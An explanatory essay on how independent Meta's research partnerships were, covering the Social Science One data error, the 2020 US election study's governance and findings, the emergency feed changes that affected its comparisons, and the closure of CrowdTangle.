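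The error is good evidence that outsiders could not reliably check the data Facebook gave them, though it does little to show that Facebook biased the data deliberately. The dataset did not include the number of users behind the counts, so nobody could notice that half of the users were missing. Meta also discouraged researchers from using other sources, such as CrowdTangle, to work out true totals, because those sources covered different accounts or devices. The advice was statistically sound, but it left researchers few ways to spot a mistake.

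Allen and colleagues had published a sign of the error but could not have recognised it. Their original paper gave 10% for the dataset and 7% for the panel with the cut-off applied. The missing users could explain that difference, but so could chance, or the fact that the panel covered only desktop computers while Facebook's data included phones. Giglietto was able to identify the error because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures about the same users. Facebook published them after a public argument about whether far-right posts dominated the site, in which one of its executives said he could not share the data behind his case. Test records with known values, added to the data before release, might have exposed the problem much sooner.

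*Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* quotes the researcher Cody Buntain, who thought he and his colleagues "shouldn't have trusted Facebook so much" and should have demanded more proof that the data were valid. But their contract with Facebook gave them little power to make demands.

The error's effect on a study depended on the research question. It had little effect on comparisons of liberals with conservatives, because the missing users belonged to neither group. But estimates of what Americans as a whole saw or clicked on could be badly wrong, and researchers had to wait for the corrected data and rerun them. Allen and colleagues found that their main conclusion still held, but that is little evidence about studies of other questions.

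Facebook supplied corrected data, and the dataset had grown to more than 40 trillion values by 2022. Other researchers later used it to question the results of the 2020 election study. Readers still cannot easily check any of this work, because the contract forbids researchers to share the data with anyone else. Fraxanet and colleagues warn that they might be unable to reproduce even their own results if Meta revoked their access or changed the dataset.

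## How independent was the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study?

In August 2020, six months after releasing the link dataset, Facebook announced a study of how its platforms were affecting that year's US presidential election. Outside academics and Facebook employees would design the research together. King and Persily explained that, unlike in their earlier project, only employees would have access to private data, so the company did not have to send it to anyone.

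Working with the company also let academics run experiments on the platforms, which they could not have done with a dataset alone. Facebook could change what consenting users saw, or pay them to leave for a few weeks, and compare them with users whose experience was unchanged. Facebook (2020) expected between 200,000 and 400,000 American adults to take part. It hoped the first papers would appear in mid-2021, but they came out in July 2023. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the data took much longer to sort and analyse than the lead researchers had expected, and that the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 extended the project.

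Michael Wagner watched the study for three years as its rapporteur, an outside observer assigned to report publicly on how the partners ran it. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy but does not think future projects should copy the arrangement. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

### How the team divided the work

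According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, researchers inside the company started the partnership. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who both chaired Social Science One committees. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics. Reissman writes in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* that the two approached fellow members of Social Science One and that nearly everyone said yes.

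Facebook had no veto over these choices, but it had some earlier influence because it had helped choose the co-chairs of Social Science One, who recommended Stroud and Tucker. Wagner accepts that a critic could call the team pre-vetted, but points out that some of its members had criticised Facebook for years.

The team chose four topics: polarisation, political participation, misinformation and knowledge, and trust in democratic institutions. For each paper, a few academics served as lead authors and held the control rights, the agreed power to decide the paper's design, analysis or wording when the partners disagreed. Meta's researchers could be co-authors but never held these rights.

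*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the experiments. The team first wrote a plan for analysing nine main outcomes, such as polarisation and turnout. Meta checked such plans for legal, privacy and practical problems. The team then filed the plan in an online registry, where it stayed sealed until publication. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants, while a control group saw their usual ads. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned both groups. Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw activity records into usable tables, and the academics reviewed and approved it. Meta's staff and the academics both analysed the data, and the academics wrote the paper.

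Registering the plan made it hard for either side to hide an unwelcome result. A team that measures enough outcomes can usually find one that changed, or report only those that didn't. With a registered plan, readers can compare the finished paper with what the team intended. The authors also listed their departures from the plan. In a study of people who left Facebook or Instagram, for example, they planned to measure each person's earlier use over 90 days but, for technical reasons, measured only 30. Registration does not protect a study that Meta rejects as a proposal, because that study never reaches the registry.

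Facebook (now Meta) reused the Social Science One contract, so it could review each finished paper but not block it. Under the original rules, Meta's executives would not see the results until a few weeks before publication. The partners later relaxed this rule, partly because the papers were taking a long time. Lead authors may now present unpublished results at conferences after a privacy check, and Meta's researchers may in turn share results inside the company.

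### The observer and his evidence

Facebook wrote in its announcement that it had invited Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and that his account would help validate the study's independence. The research team says that it appointed him. Either way, Meta had a part in choosing the person who would judge it. One of the 17 academics, Young Mie Kim, worked at Wagner's university.

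Meta did not employ Wagner. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists almost $11.8 million in research support, none of it from Meta or for his work as rapporteur. He may have done that work as part of his university job, although a list of grants need not include a personal fee. His verdict is better evidence of his independence. He advised other academics against repeating the project, which an observer who wanted to please Meta would be unlikely to do.

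He based his assessment on more than 500 hours of observation, covering 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person, and on 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team. He also interviewed other Meta employees, research funders and outside experts, and had access to emails, drafts, code, the project's governing documents and the journals' reviews of the papers.

Wagner could not observe some parts of the project. The academics began meeting in March 2020, and by the time he joined in June they were rushing to register their studies and get them through ethics review. He describes meetings between the two teams and among the academics, but he had to rely mostly on Meta's employees to tell him what they said to one another.

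Wagner's article *Independence by Permission*, published in *Science* alongside the first papers, set out four conditions for truly independent research on social media. A study must not depend wholly on the company for funding, and its researchers must have access to the raw data, be able to learn from people inside the platform how it operates, and be able to guide which work gets priority. In his interview with Hendrix, Wagner said the study failed the conditions on funding and raw data and partly met the other two.

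### Money and raw data

Meta paid the participants and funded recruitment and data collection. A user who agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks could earn $150, plus at least $30 for answering the surveys. Wagner thinks academics probably could not have run such experiments and surveys any other way.

The academics took no money from Meta. Tucker told Kurt Wagner (2020), a Bloomberg reporter, that this was "crucial to our independence". Support from their universities and from foundations, including Knight, Hewlett, Sloan and Charles Koch, paid for research assistants and time away from teaching. The ban on Meta's money applied only to this project. Allcott and colleagues note that at least one co-author of the advertising paper has disclosed other relationships that might be relevant.

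Wagner doubts that the ban would work everywhere. The academics in this study could find the money for assistants and their own public relations firm, but many experts at poorer universities, especially outside the United States, could not. If every partnership had the same ban, some of the people who know most about a country's politics would be unable to join.

By staying off Meta's payroll, the academics also gave up access to the raw data. Scholars who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them use the company's records directly. Wagner told Times Higher Education that this team had that option and rejected it. The study therefore failed his test on raw data partly because the academics were trying to protect their independence in another way. As long as Meta let only employees handle the raw records, no team could have had both the data and complete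 financial separation from the company.

The academics found partial substitutes. They reviewed Meta's code and sometimes wrote their own. They viewed samples and results on a Meta researcher's shared screen. Where possible, they also reran analyses in Meta's secure system on data without names or other identifying details.

An academic reviewing the code could have noticed if a line of it had dropped half of the American users, as happened in the link dataset. But academics can't tell from code whether Meta recorded every view, or whether it has a better measure of the same thing in another database.

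As a further safeguard, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, promised an archive at the University of Michigan where other researchers could rerun the analyses on de-identified data (Clegg, 2023, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*). This would let outsiders catch statistical errors, but they too would have to start from data that Meta's staff had prepared.

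### Honest answers to precise questions

The academics learned far more than outsiders usually do about how Facebook gathers and organises its data, how long it keeps them, and how much work it takes to prepare them for social scientists to analyse. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers were committed scholars who would answer a precise question truthfully, but were very unlikely to volunteer anything else they knew.

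Academics can only ask for data they have some reason to think exist. Wagner wrote in *Science* that "researchers don't know what they don't know", a line that CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* quotes. For example, an academic might ask for a list of each participant's friends and be told, truthfully, that it isn't available. A measure of how politically mixed those friends were might have been available and served her purpose just as well, but she would have had to think to ask for it.

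Something similar may have happened with one of the *Science* papers. Its lead authors wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta would not provide this network data for individual users. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done that. When the academic said Meta had told them no, the Meta researcher explained that another of the project's papers was using different kinds of network data.

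Wagner says he cannot know whether Meta's researchers held something back or the two sides misunderstood each other. The reference to different kinds of data makes a misunderstanding plausible, since Meta could have refused to share individual records but been willing to supply something less sensitive. It could also reasonably have objected to sharing individual records on privacy grounds, because a list of someone's friends identifies people who never agreed to join a study. Whether or not anyone meant to mislead them, the authors learned too late that they might have had an alternative, and they published the paper without it.

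The former employees were describing what their colleagues would probably do, which is weak evidence of what they did. Wagner saw possible signs of holding back only over access to data. He found Meta's researchers eager to offer suggestions on methods. The two sides often disagreed about which method to use, and the academics sometimes took the advice. Wagner and several participants also told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested. That counts in the company's favour, but the academics may not have known everything they could request.

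Meta was more willing to share totals, such as how many people had liked posts containing misinformation, than to let researchers examine what people had written. Some of the academics wanted to study the posts themselves, for example to train software to recognise hateful language. Wagner thinks this made Meta nervous about both privacy and public relations. Those motives are hard to separate, because the same post can identify a user and embarrass the company.

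### The experiments Meta ruled out

At first, some of the academics wanted to invent new Facebook features and test whether they reduced polarisation or helped people to believe true claims. Meta would not allow this or anything else that required it to engineer a new kind of Facebook. The academics could only remove or change existing features, for example by taking reshared posts out of the feed or showing posts in chronological order.

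This restricted what the study could discover. An experiment that removes reshared posts can show whether people become less polarised without them. Even if they don't, a feed that nobody has built yet might reduce polarisation. A regulator deciding what to demand of Facebook would want to know about both kinds of change, but the study could test only the first.

The refusal is hard to reconcile with Facebook's promise in 2020 not to restrict the academics' questions, but it fits better with the terms that the University of Texas at Austin describes, which let Meta reject a design for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Time was a plausible logistical obstacle. The academics first met in March and the study began in August, and building a new feature and checking that it was safe to use during an election could easily have taken longer than that. Wagner does not say whether Meta gave this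 explanation. Either way, the academics had to rely on Meta's engineers and managers to tell them what was feasible.

The project also covered only one country. Hendrix raised a concern he had heard from the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen that Facebook had made no comparable effort in more fragile democracies. Wagner thinks the narrow scope helped the academics manage an already enormous project, and that repeating a dozen or more papers in several countries would probably have quadrupled Meta's costs. But the partners could have studied two questions in six countries. Instead, 17 prominent scholars spent years on a single American election, which left them less time for other research.

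### Why the experiments came first

With about 17 papers planned, the team had to decide which to finish first. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed what people saw on the platforms. They told Wagner in interviews that they thought these papers were the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed to the order. Three of the four papers published in July 2023 reported such experiments, and all three found no significant effect on political attitudes.

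A cynic could conclude from the order of publication that Meta wanted the first headlines to be about how little harm it had done. Wagner said, in remarks from *Science* reproduced in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, that one could read the order as an attempt to weaken the case for new regulation. He also warned in his article that the first papers might get the most public attention even if later ones found larger effects. The later papers were slow to appear, and a year later Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, counted only five published papers.

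Wagner also gives an innocent explanation for why the experiments came first. They were quicker to analyse because they required less merging of data from different sources, and leading journals favour experiments because they can show cause and effect. The remaining paper from July 2023 also fits poorly with the cynical explanation. It was not an experiment, and it found that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news on Facebook, a finding that a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to release first.

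The academics could instead have begun with a broad study of the information that circulated on Facebook, which would have taken more work. That study's lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper to get tenure, whereas more of the early papers' lead authors already held senior posts.

Wagner describes the order of the papers as a joint decision that Meta guided. He does not claim that Meta was trying to manage the headlines, and his evidence could not establish that, because the papers that Meta expected to show small effects were also the ones the team could finish fastest.

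### What the academics controlled

Wagner writes that the collaboration produced independent research, but ends his article by declaring that "independence by permission is not independent at all". The two statements concern different decisions. Once Meta had agreed to a study, the academics decided how to design it, interpret the results and write them up, and the company largely respected that. But Meta decided whether there would be a project at all, which kinds of experiment it would allow and which data it would provide. In Wagner's words, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

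The academics also kept control of their publicity. They refused to let Meta's public relations staff join their discussions about how to describe the findings. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly and Meta waited, but the academics had no power over what he wrote. Clegg claimed the academics had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence", although Meta's employees prepared the data and ran much of the analysis. Wagner thinks some of Clegg's claims about the results also went further than the papers did.

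The participants defend the project by saying that they had final say over the research and the writing, and that Meta could not censor their findings. Wagner agrees on both points. He and the participants differ more over the precedent the study set. Tucker told Times Higher Education that it showed the value of platforms sharing data with outside researchers. Stroud told Reissman that she hoped it would persuade more companies to share. Wagner worries that companies will instead offer remarkable opportunities to a select few academics, who will give up some of their independence to get them.

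*Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* gives a reason to share that worry by comparing the partnership with industry-funded work on drugs, tobacco and food. Academics in those fields can often produce their own data if they distrust a company's, but a social scientist who turns down Meta's terms may be unable to do the study at all.

Some of the project's faults came from haste, and a future partnership could avoid them. Wagner told Times Higher Education that the academics had entered an "arranged marriage" with dozens of Meta employees and had quickly made many decisions that nobody should repeat. He recommends more time to prepare. He told Hendrix that the study would ideally have started in January 2019, nearly two years before the election, with some experiments early in the campaign and others late to see whether timing changed the results.

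More time would not have made Meta's researchers freer to talk about what they knew. Wagner therefore wants regulations that protect platform employees who share data or explain how the company works. He also wants outside researchers to have raw data, with proper protection for users, so that they can do work the company cannot stop.

Munger, a political scientist, agrees with Wagner that the work was excellent but the arrangement was a poor model. He does not expect anyone to repeat the study because, he argues, Meta's circumstances and its platforms had changed too much by 2024. The academics' control rights covered the papers they had already agreed on with Meta but did not let them run the experiments again.

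## Did Meta's control affect what the 2020 study found?

The academics decided how to analyse and describe their experiments, but Meta still ran Facebook, and it changed the ordinary news feed during the months of the experiments. Three of the experiments used that feed as their comparison. The changes probably distorted one published result, on how much untrustworthy content the ordinary feed shows. There is less reason to think the changes hid a large effect on people's politics.

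### Different feeds, similar opinions

The three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and each altered the feed in one way. Participants who kept their usual feed were the control group. The team invited all participants to complete five surveys before and after the election. Tech Policy Press reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation to the experiment on reshared posts, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. The researchers weighted the results to resemble Facebook's users in political leaning, activity and number of friends, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured.

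Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Their experiment had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and some turned to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, 48.1% of what they saw came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and they saw almost half as much uncivil content. But the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two thirds higher. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta's algorithm demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, which a chronological feed does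 not do.

The team had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation, both on policy issues and in how much people disliked the other party. It found no significant change in either, or in political knowledge or turnout.

Another experiment removed every reshared post from the feed. Participants saw far less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news afterwards, but they were no less polarised. They spent only about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group did. The treated group spent 64% more time there than the typical American user, and the control group spent 73% more.

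*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with 23,377 users. For the treated group, Meta demoted all content, political or not, from friends, Pages and groups that seemed to share the participant's politics. This cut what participants saw from such sources by about a third. Most of what replaced it came from neutral sources rather than from the other side. None of the eight attitudes the team had registered in advance changed measurably.

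In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2024) tested a more drastic change. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and asked 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest stayed away for only the first week. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news and took less part in politics, mainly online. Polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.030 in the Instagram group, and neither result was statistically significant. A fall of 0.031 standard deviations would move a person of average polarisation from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

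Stroud and Tucker said in a statement from the University of Texas at Austin that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may have already shaped people's attitudes years earlier, or people may have also been getting political information from other sources. David Garcia of the University of Konstanz offered another explanation, telling a reporter that polarisation is "a collective phenomenon". If one user gets a chronological feed, her friends still pass on what the algorithm showed them, and politicians and newspapers still write for an audience with ranked feeds. Changing everyone's feed at once might have a different effect, but the experiments could not test that.

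### Nine papers of sixteen

Clegg said in July 2023 that the project would produce 16 papers. By December 2026, the team had published nine in journals and released a working paper. Stanford's *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?* says the analysis is continuing.

Two of the recent papers describe experiments, and neither found an effect on attitudes. The political advertising experiment by Allcott and colleagues covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Most of the presidential ads had targeted the parties' own supporters, who needed little persuading. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that cut the content participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. It found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

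Other results reflected less well on Meta. The working paper, summarised in NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*, found that people felt slightly better after leaving the platforms. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, although the Instagram result was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, about 15% of the platform's active American adults, and three of them accounted for more than 70% of the people reached.

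These papers count against any simple theory that Meta suppressed bad news. They say little about the seven that have yet to appear.

### The control group's feed changed

Around the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its news feed, called break-glass measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 of them during the chronological feed experiment and say that Facebook designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned the changes. Chhandak Bagchi, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told University College Dublin that the overlap in dates between the changes and the experiment first alarmed his team.

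The overlap matters because Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with the control group's algorithmic feed, and Facebook's algorithm was unusual for part of that autumn. A reader who assumed the control group's feed was normal would overestimate how much untrustworthy content Facebook's everyday algorithm filters out.

To estimate the size of the change, Bagchi and colleagues used the dataset of links that Facebook had built for Social Science One. They tracked views of more than a thousand news outlets and sorted the outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

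Evidence from the election project itself supports them. In a paper published in December 2024, some of the same academics and Meta researchers traced how posts spread on Facebook between July 2020 and February 2021. Views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote, and the team thought the break-glass measures had been particularly effective. The finding suggests that the feed had begun to change before 3 November. Neither analysis proves that the measures caused the fall, because they applied across the platform and no group of users kept the old feed for comparison.

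### How much difference could 24% make?

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length would have had about 59. Suppose the emergency measures had reduced the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, it would have been:

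0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78

The share of untrustworthy posts would then have been about 22% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, instead of 41% lower. Almost half of the reported gap would have come from the emergency measures.

This calculation only illustrates what could have happened. It assumes that the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall, but the supply of election news was also changing from week to week. Bagchi and colleagues mention that a surge in election misinformation might have increased their figure. This could happen if the surge came before the vote and made the later fall look steeper.

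It also assumes that the measures were in force for the whole experiment. The fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, and only 51 of the experiment's 91 days came on or after that date. If the 24% applied only to those days, and people saw about the same amount of content each day, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's.

The measures may also have affected the chronological feed. Misinformation that Facebook deleted would have disappeared from both feeds, and if fewer people saw a post in a ranked feed, fewer could have reshared it into a chronological one. If the measures reduced untrustworthy content in both feeds, they distorted the comparison less than the calculation implies.

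The two teams also used different measures, so a 24% fall on one would not necessarily be a 24% fall on the other. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links from outlets with poor or mixed ratings, and only links that users had shared at least 100 times. Guess and colleagues counted every post from a source with two or more reports against it, whether or not it contained a link.

Even in the most generous version of the calculation, the ordinary algorithm shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. The emergency measures would have had to cut the algorithmic feed's share of such content by 41% to account for the whole gap.

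### Validity and generality

Guess and colleagues replied that the emergency measures might limit how far their results apply to other periods but did not invalidate the experiment. They are right that the experiment was valid, because they assigned people to the two feeds at random and both groups lived through the same election. The difference between the groups is therefore a fair measure of what the chronological feed did in those three months.

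But Guess and colleagues drew a wider conclusion in their abstract, that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of phenomena such as growing polarisation. Judging that claim requires knowing whether the algorithm in the experiment was typical. They acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but did not mention that Facebook had changed its system halfway through. Bagchi and colleagues showed that this omission was serious, but not that the everyday algorithm spreads misinformation or polarises anyone.

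*Science* took a similar view. In September 2024 it published the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), so that readers of the paper would learn of the problem. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, said no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing at the time. If so, the academics could have described the changes in the paper, because they had the final say over its wording.

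The academics could not have fully described the changes to the public, however, unless Meta had released more information. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still unknown outside the company. The academics had to register their plans in advance, but Facebook did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by improving its feed while it knows researchers are watching. Nobody has shown that Meta did so, and it had an obvious reason to limit false claims of voter fraud in November 2020 whether or not anyone was studying it.

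The emergency measures might also have hidden an effect on attitudes. If Facebook's everyday feed polarises people and the calmer feed of late 2020 did not, replacing the calmer feed with a chronological one would show no benefit. Bagchi and colleagues had no data on attitudes, so they could not test this. The experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues makes one version of this explanation less likely, because they removed far more untrustworthy content than the emergency measures seem to have, and still found no measurable effect. But their experiment also ran during the 2020 election, and the emergency measures may have calmed the feed in ways that a count of untrustworthy sources does not measure.

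### Effects too small to detect

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there was no effect or that the experiment could not detect one. Munger, who admired the research but not the partnership, thinks the 2020 study was too weak to detect some effects that could decide an election.

Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that holding an expensive, unrepeatable experiment to strict thresholds registered in advance tilted the project towards null findings that suited Meta. His main example is the deactivation experiment, in which leaving Facebook lowered Donald Trump's net vote by an estimated 0.026 per participant, or 2.6 votes per hundred people. That would be enough to matter in a close race, but the estimate did not meet the team's registered threshold, so it counts as a null result.

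The rules were strict because the team measured many outcomes. An experiment that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck, even if there are no real effects. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each outcome, but they then miss more of the small effects that are real. The estimate for Facebook and polarisation barely met the usual threshold before the correction and failed it afterwards.

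Munger's point is strong for votes but weaker for polarisation. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of leaving Facebook on dislike of the other party ran from a fall of 0.062 standard deviations to almost exactly zero, so a larger fall over those six weeks is unlikely. Even a fall of 0.062 would move a person of average polarisation only to about the 47th or 48th percentile. For turnout, the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points, and campaigns work hard to achieve smaller effects than that.

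All of this could have happened without interference from Meta. Correcting for multiple outcomes is good practice, and the team committed to a threshold before seeing the results. Meta's control matters more for the natural next step, repeating the experiment with more people at the next election. According to Munger, the whole project cost Meta roughly $20 million to $25 million, about 0.019% of its 2023 revenue.

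### Counting by link or by website

Not all critics thought the project's papers favored Facebook. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher who was by then at New York University, argued in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023) that one of the papers had made Facebook's algorithm look worse than the data justified.

The paper, led by Sandra González-Bailón, found that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news. It covered 208 million American users and about 640,000 links from 35,000 websites. For each item, the team compared the people who could have seen it, because a friend, Page or group had posted it, with the people who did see it after the algorithm ranked their feeds. If the second audience was more politically divided than the first, the algorithm had probably helped to separate conservatives from liberals. When the team sorted the news by website,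 the second audience was more divided.

Messing objected that websites are too coarse a unit for measuring segregation. If liberals watched only liberal videos on YouTube and conservatives watched only conservative ones, the two groups would overlap completely when counted by website but not at all when counted by link. If the algorithm then showed both groups fewer videos and more articles from partisan news sites, segregation by website would rise, even though the two groups had never seen the same content. The paper also gave figures by link, and in those Messing saw no meaningful overall difference between what people could have seen and what they did see.

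González-Bailón and her co-author David Lazer replied in *Science* that the figures by link did show an increase in segregation for posts from users and Pages, and among people with a strong interest in politics. For posts from groups, the algorithm substantially reduced segregation. They added that another measure, of how far audiences cluster at the political extremes, rose after ranking whether they counted by link or by website.

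Messing has the stronger argument about the overall figure, because the reply relies on subgroups and a different measure. González-Bailón and Lazer are right that an average near zero can hide opposing effects. Both sides could argue from the published figures because the team had reported results by link as well as by website. Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* calls the disputed claim the main evidence in the journal's special issue that Meta's algorithms divide people.

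### Who defined "like-minded"?

The academics relied on Meta for some of their categories as well as their data. To decide which sources were like-minded, for example, they used Facebook's software for predicting whether a user was liberal or conservative. If the software misclassified a liberal participant as a conservative, the experiment would have hidden posts from her opponents instead of her allies. Enough such mistakes would make a real effect look smaller. Nobody has shown that there were many, but outsiders can't easily check.

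Nicole Krause, Isabelle Freiling and Dietram Scheufele criticised this kind of dependence in *PNAS* in June 2025. In the University of Utah's *'The elephant in the room' for science communication*, Freiling asked whether researchers were getting true results or "finding what platforms wants us to find". The article said that such projects give companies control over how researchers code their variables, and that platforms invest in research that would absolve them of responsibility for harm.

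González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agreed that companies have too much power over data but strongly rejected both descriptions of their work. The critics' side answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that reliance on a platform's classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that peer reviewers cannot judge the work properly if authors do not disclose this reliance. The reply also said that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

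The critics are right that a study can depend on a company's categories even if the company never touches the analysis. But the academics had reviewed and approved the code that turned Meta's records into variables, so "control" overstates Meta's role. Even if Meta wanted to absolve platforms, as critics charge, that would not show that the academics shared this aim or that the results were wrong. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* concedes that such influence is hard to prove even where people suspect it. That difficulty is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't establish that influence took place.

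### What Clegg told the public

In his public summary, Clegg wrote that the first four papers agreed with a growing number of other studies. Together, he said, they offered "little evidence" that the main features of Facebook and Instagram "alone" produce harmful polarisation or do much to change people's political attitudes. He also wrote that the papers challenged the common belief that resharing drives polarisation.

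Clegg's account was partly fair. He said that the questions were not fully settled and acknowledged that the team had found considerable segregation in political news. The experiment that removed reshared posts also counted against the idea that resharing polarises people within a few months. But the experiments changed one feature at a time, for three months, for people who had mostly been using Facebook for years, so they could not show whether the platform had helped to polarise the country over the previous decade. The word "alone" also made his claim easy to defend, because a critic can think Facebook made polarisation worse without thinking it was the only cause.

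Stroud told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Platformer, that the papers' conclusions "don't support all of those statements" and that Clegg's was "not the statement we would make". According to Just Security's *The Meta Studies*, Brendan Nyhan, one of the lead authors, read the findings more narrowly and thought they made some proposed remedies look less promising than people had hoped. His conclusion concerns three changes to the feed and leaves open how much harm Facebook had done. A year later, critics argued in Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* that none of the new work was substantial enough to outweigh evidence from inside Meta.

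*Science* overstated the findings in the other direction. It headlined its special issue "Wired to Split" and refused when Meta and the outside researchers both asked it to add a question mark. Meagan Phelan, who worked on the issue, wrote to Meta that the research suggested its algorithms were "an important part of what is keeping people divided". The experiments had found no such effect on attitudes, and two months later Messing disputed the evidence that the algorithm separated audiences.

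Clegg published his summary 14 months before *Science* printed the letter about the emergency measures. He described the partnership as unusually transparent and did not mention that Facebook had changed its feed during the experiments.

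## What was lost when Meta closed CrowdTangle?

Social Science One and the 2020 election study gave selected academics data that nobody else outside the company had, while CrowdTangle offered shallower data to many more people. Tens of thousands of researchers, journalists and civil society groups used it to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*.

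Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011 and offered it to publishers such as BuzzFeed, CNN and Vox. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let researchers and media partners use it for free. Kerr (2024) writes in *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* that no major social network had previously given the public a tool for watching trends in real time.

### What the tool measured

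CrowdTangle users could search public posts for a keyword and see how many reactions, comments and shares each one had. *Information disorders on Italian Facebook during COVID-19 infodemic* (2020) used the tool to collect 1.59 million posts about the coronavirus from 87,426 pages and groups. CrowdTangle left out private profiles and private groups. It showed view counts for videos, but not how many people had seen other posts.

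CrowdTangle's coverage of public posts was also uneven. According to *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), it included more than six million pages and groups, including all those with at least 100,000 followers or members, and added smaller ones at users' request. Researchers who study misinformation tend to request pages that spread it, so CrowdTangle may have overrepresented those pages.

Even so, outsiders learned a lot from interactions alone. A New York University group analysed more than 8 million posts from almost 3,000 news and information sources and found that far-right accounts known for spreading misinformation drew more engagement than other kinds of accounts, as NPR Illinois reported. In 2020, Facebook gave election boards in every US state access to CrowdTangle so that they could spot false claims about voting.

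### The top-ten lists

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, set up an automated Twitter account that listed the ten link posts from American Facebook pages with the most reactions, shares and comments combined each day. Fabio Giglietto, who later discovered the error in Facebook's link dataset, helped him. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly topped the list.

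Facebook executives reasonably objected that interactions were a poor guide to what most people saw. Suppose two million people see a weather report and 10,000 react, while 300,000 people see an angry column and 30,000 react. The column would rank far higher on Roose's list, although nearly seven times as many people saw the weather report.

Ranking posts by reach, the number of people who saw each one, would have resolved the objection. But false and misleading stories also rose to the top of lists ranked this way, and Silverman warned in an email quoted by Nieman Lab that such a list "isn't a total win from a comms point of view".

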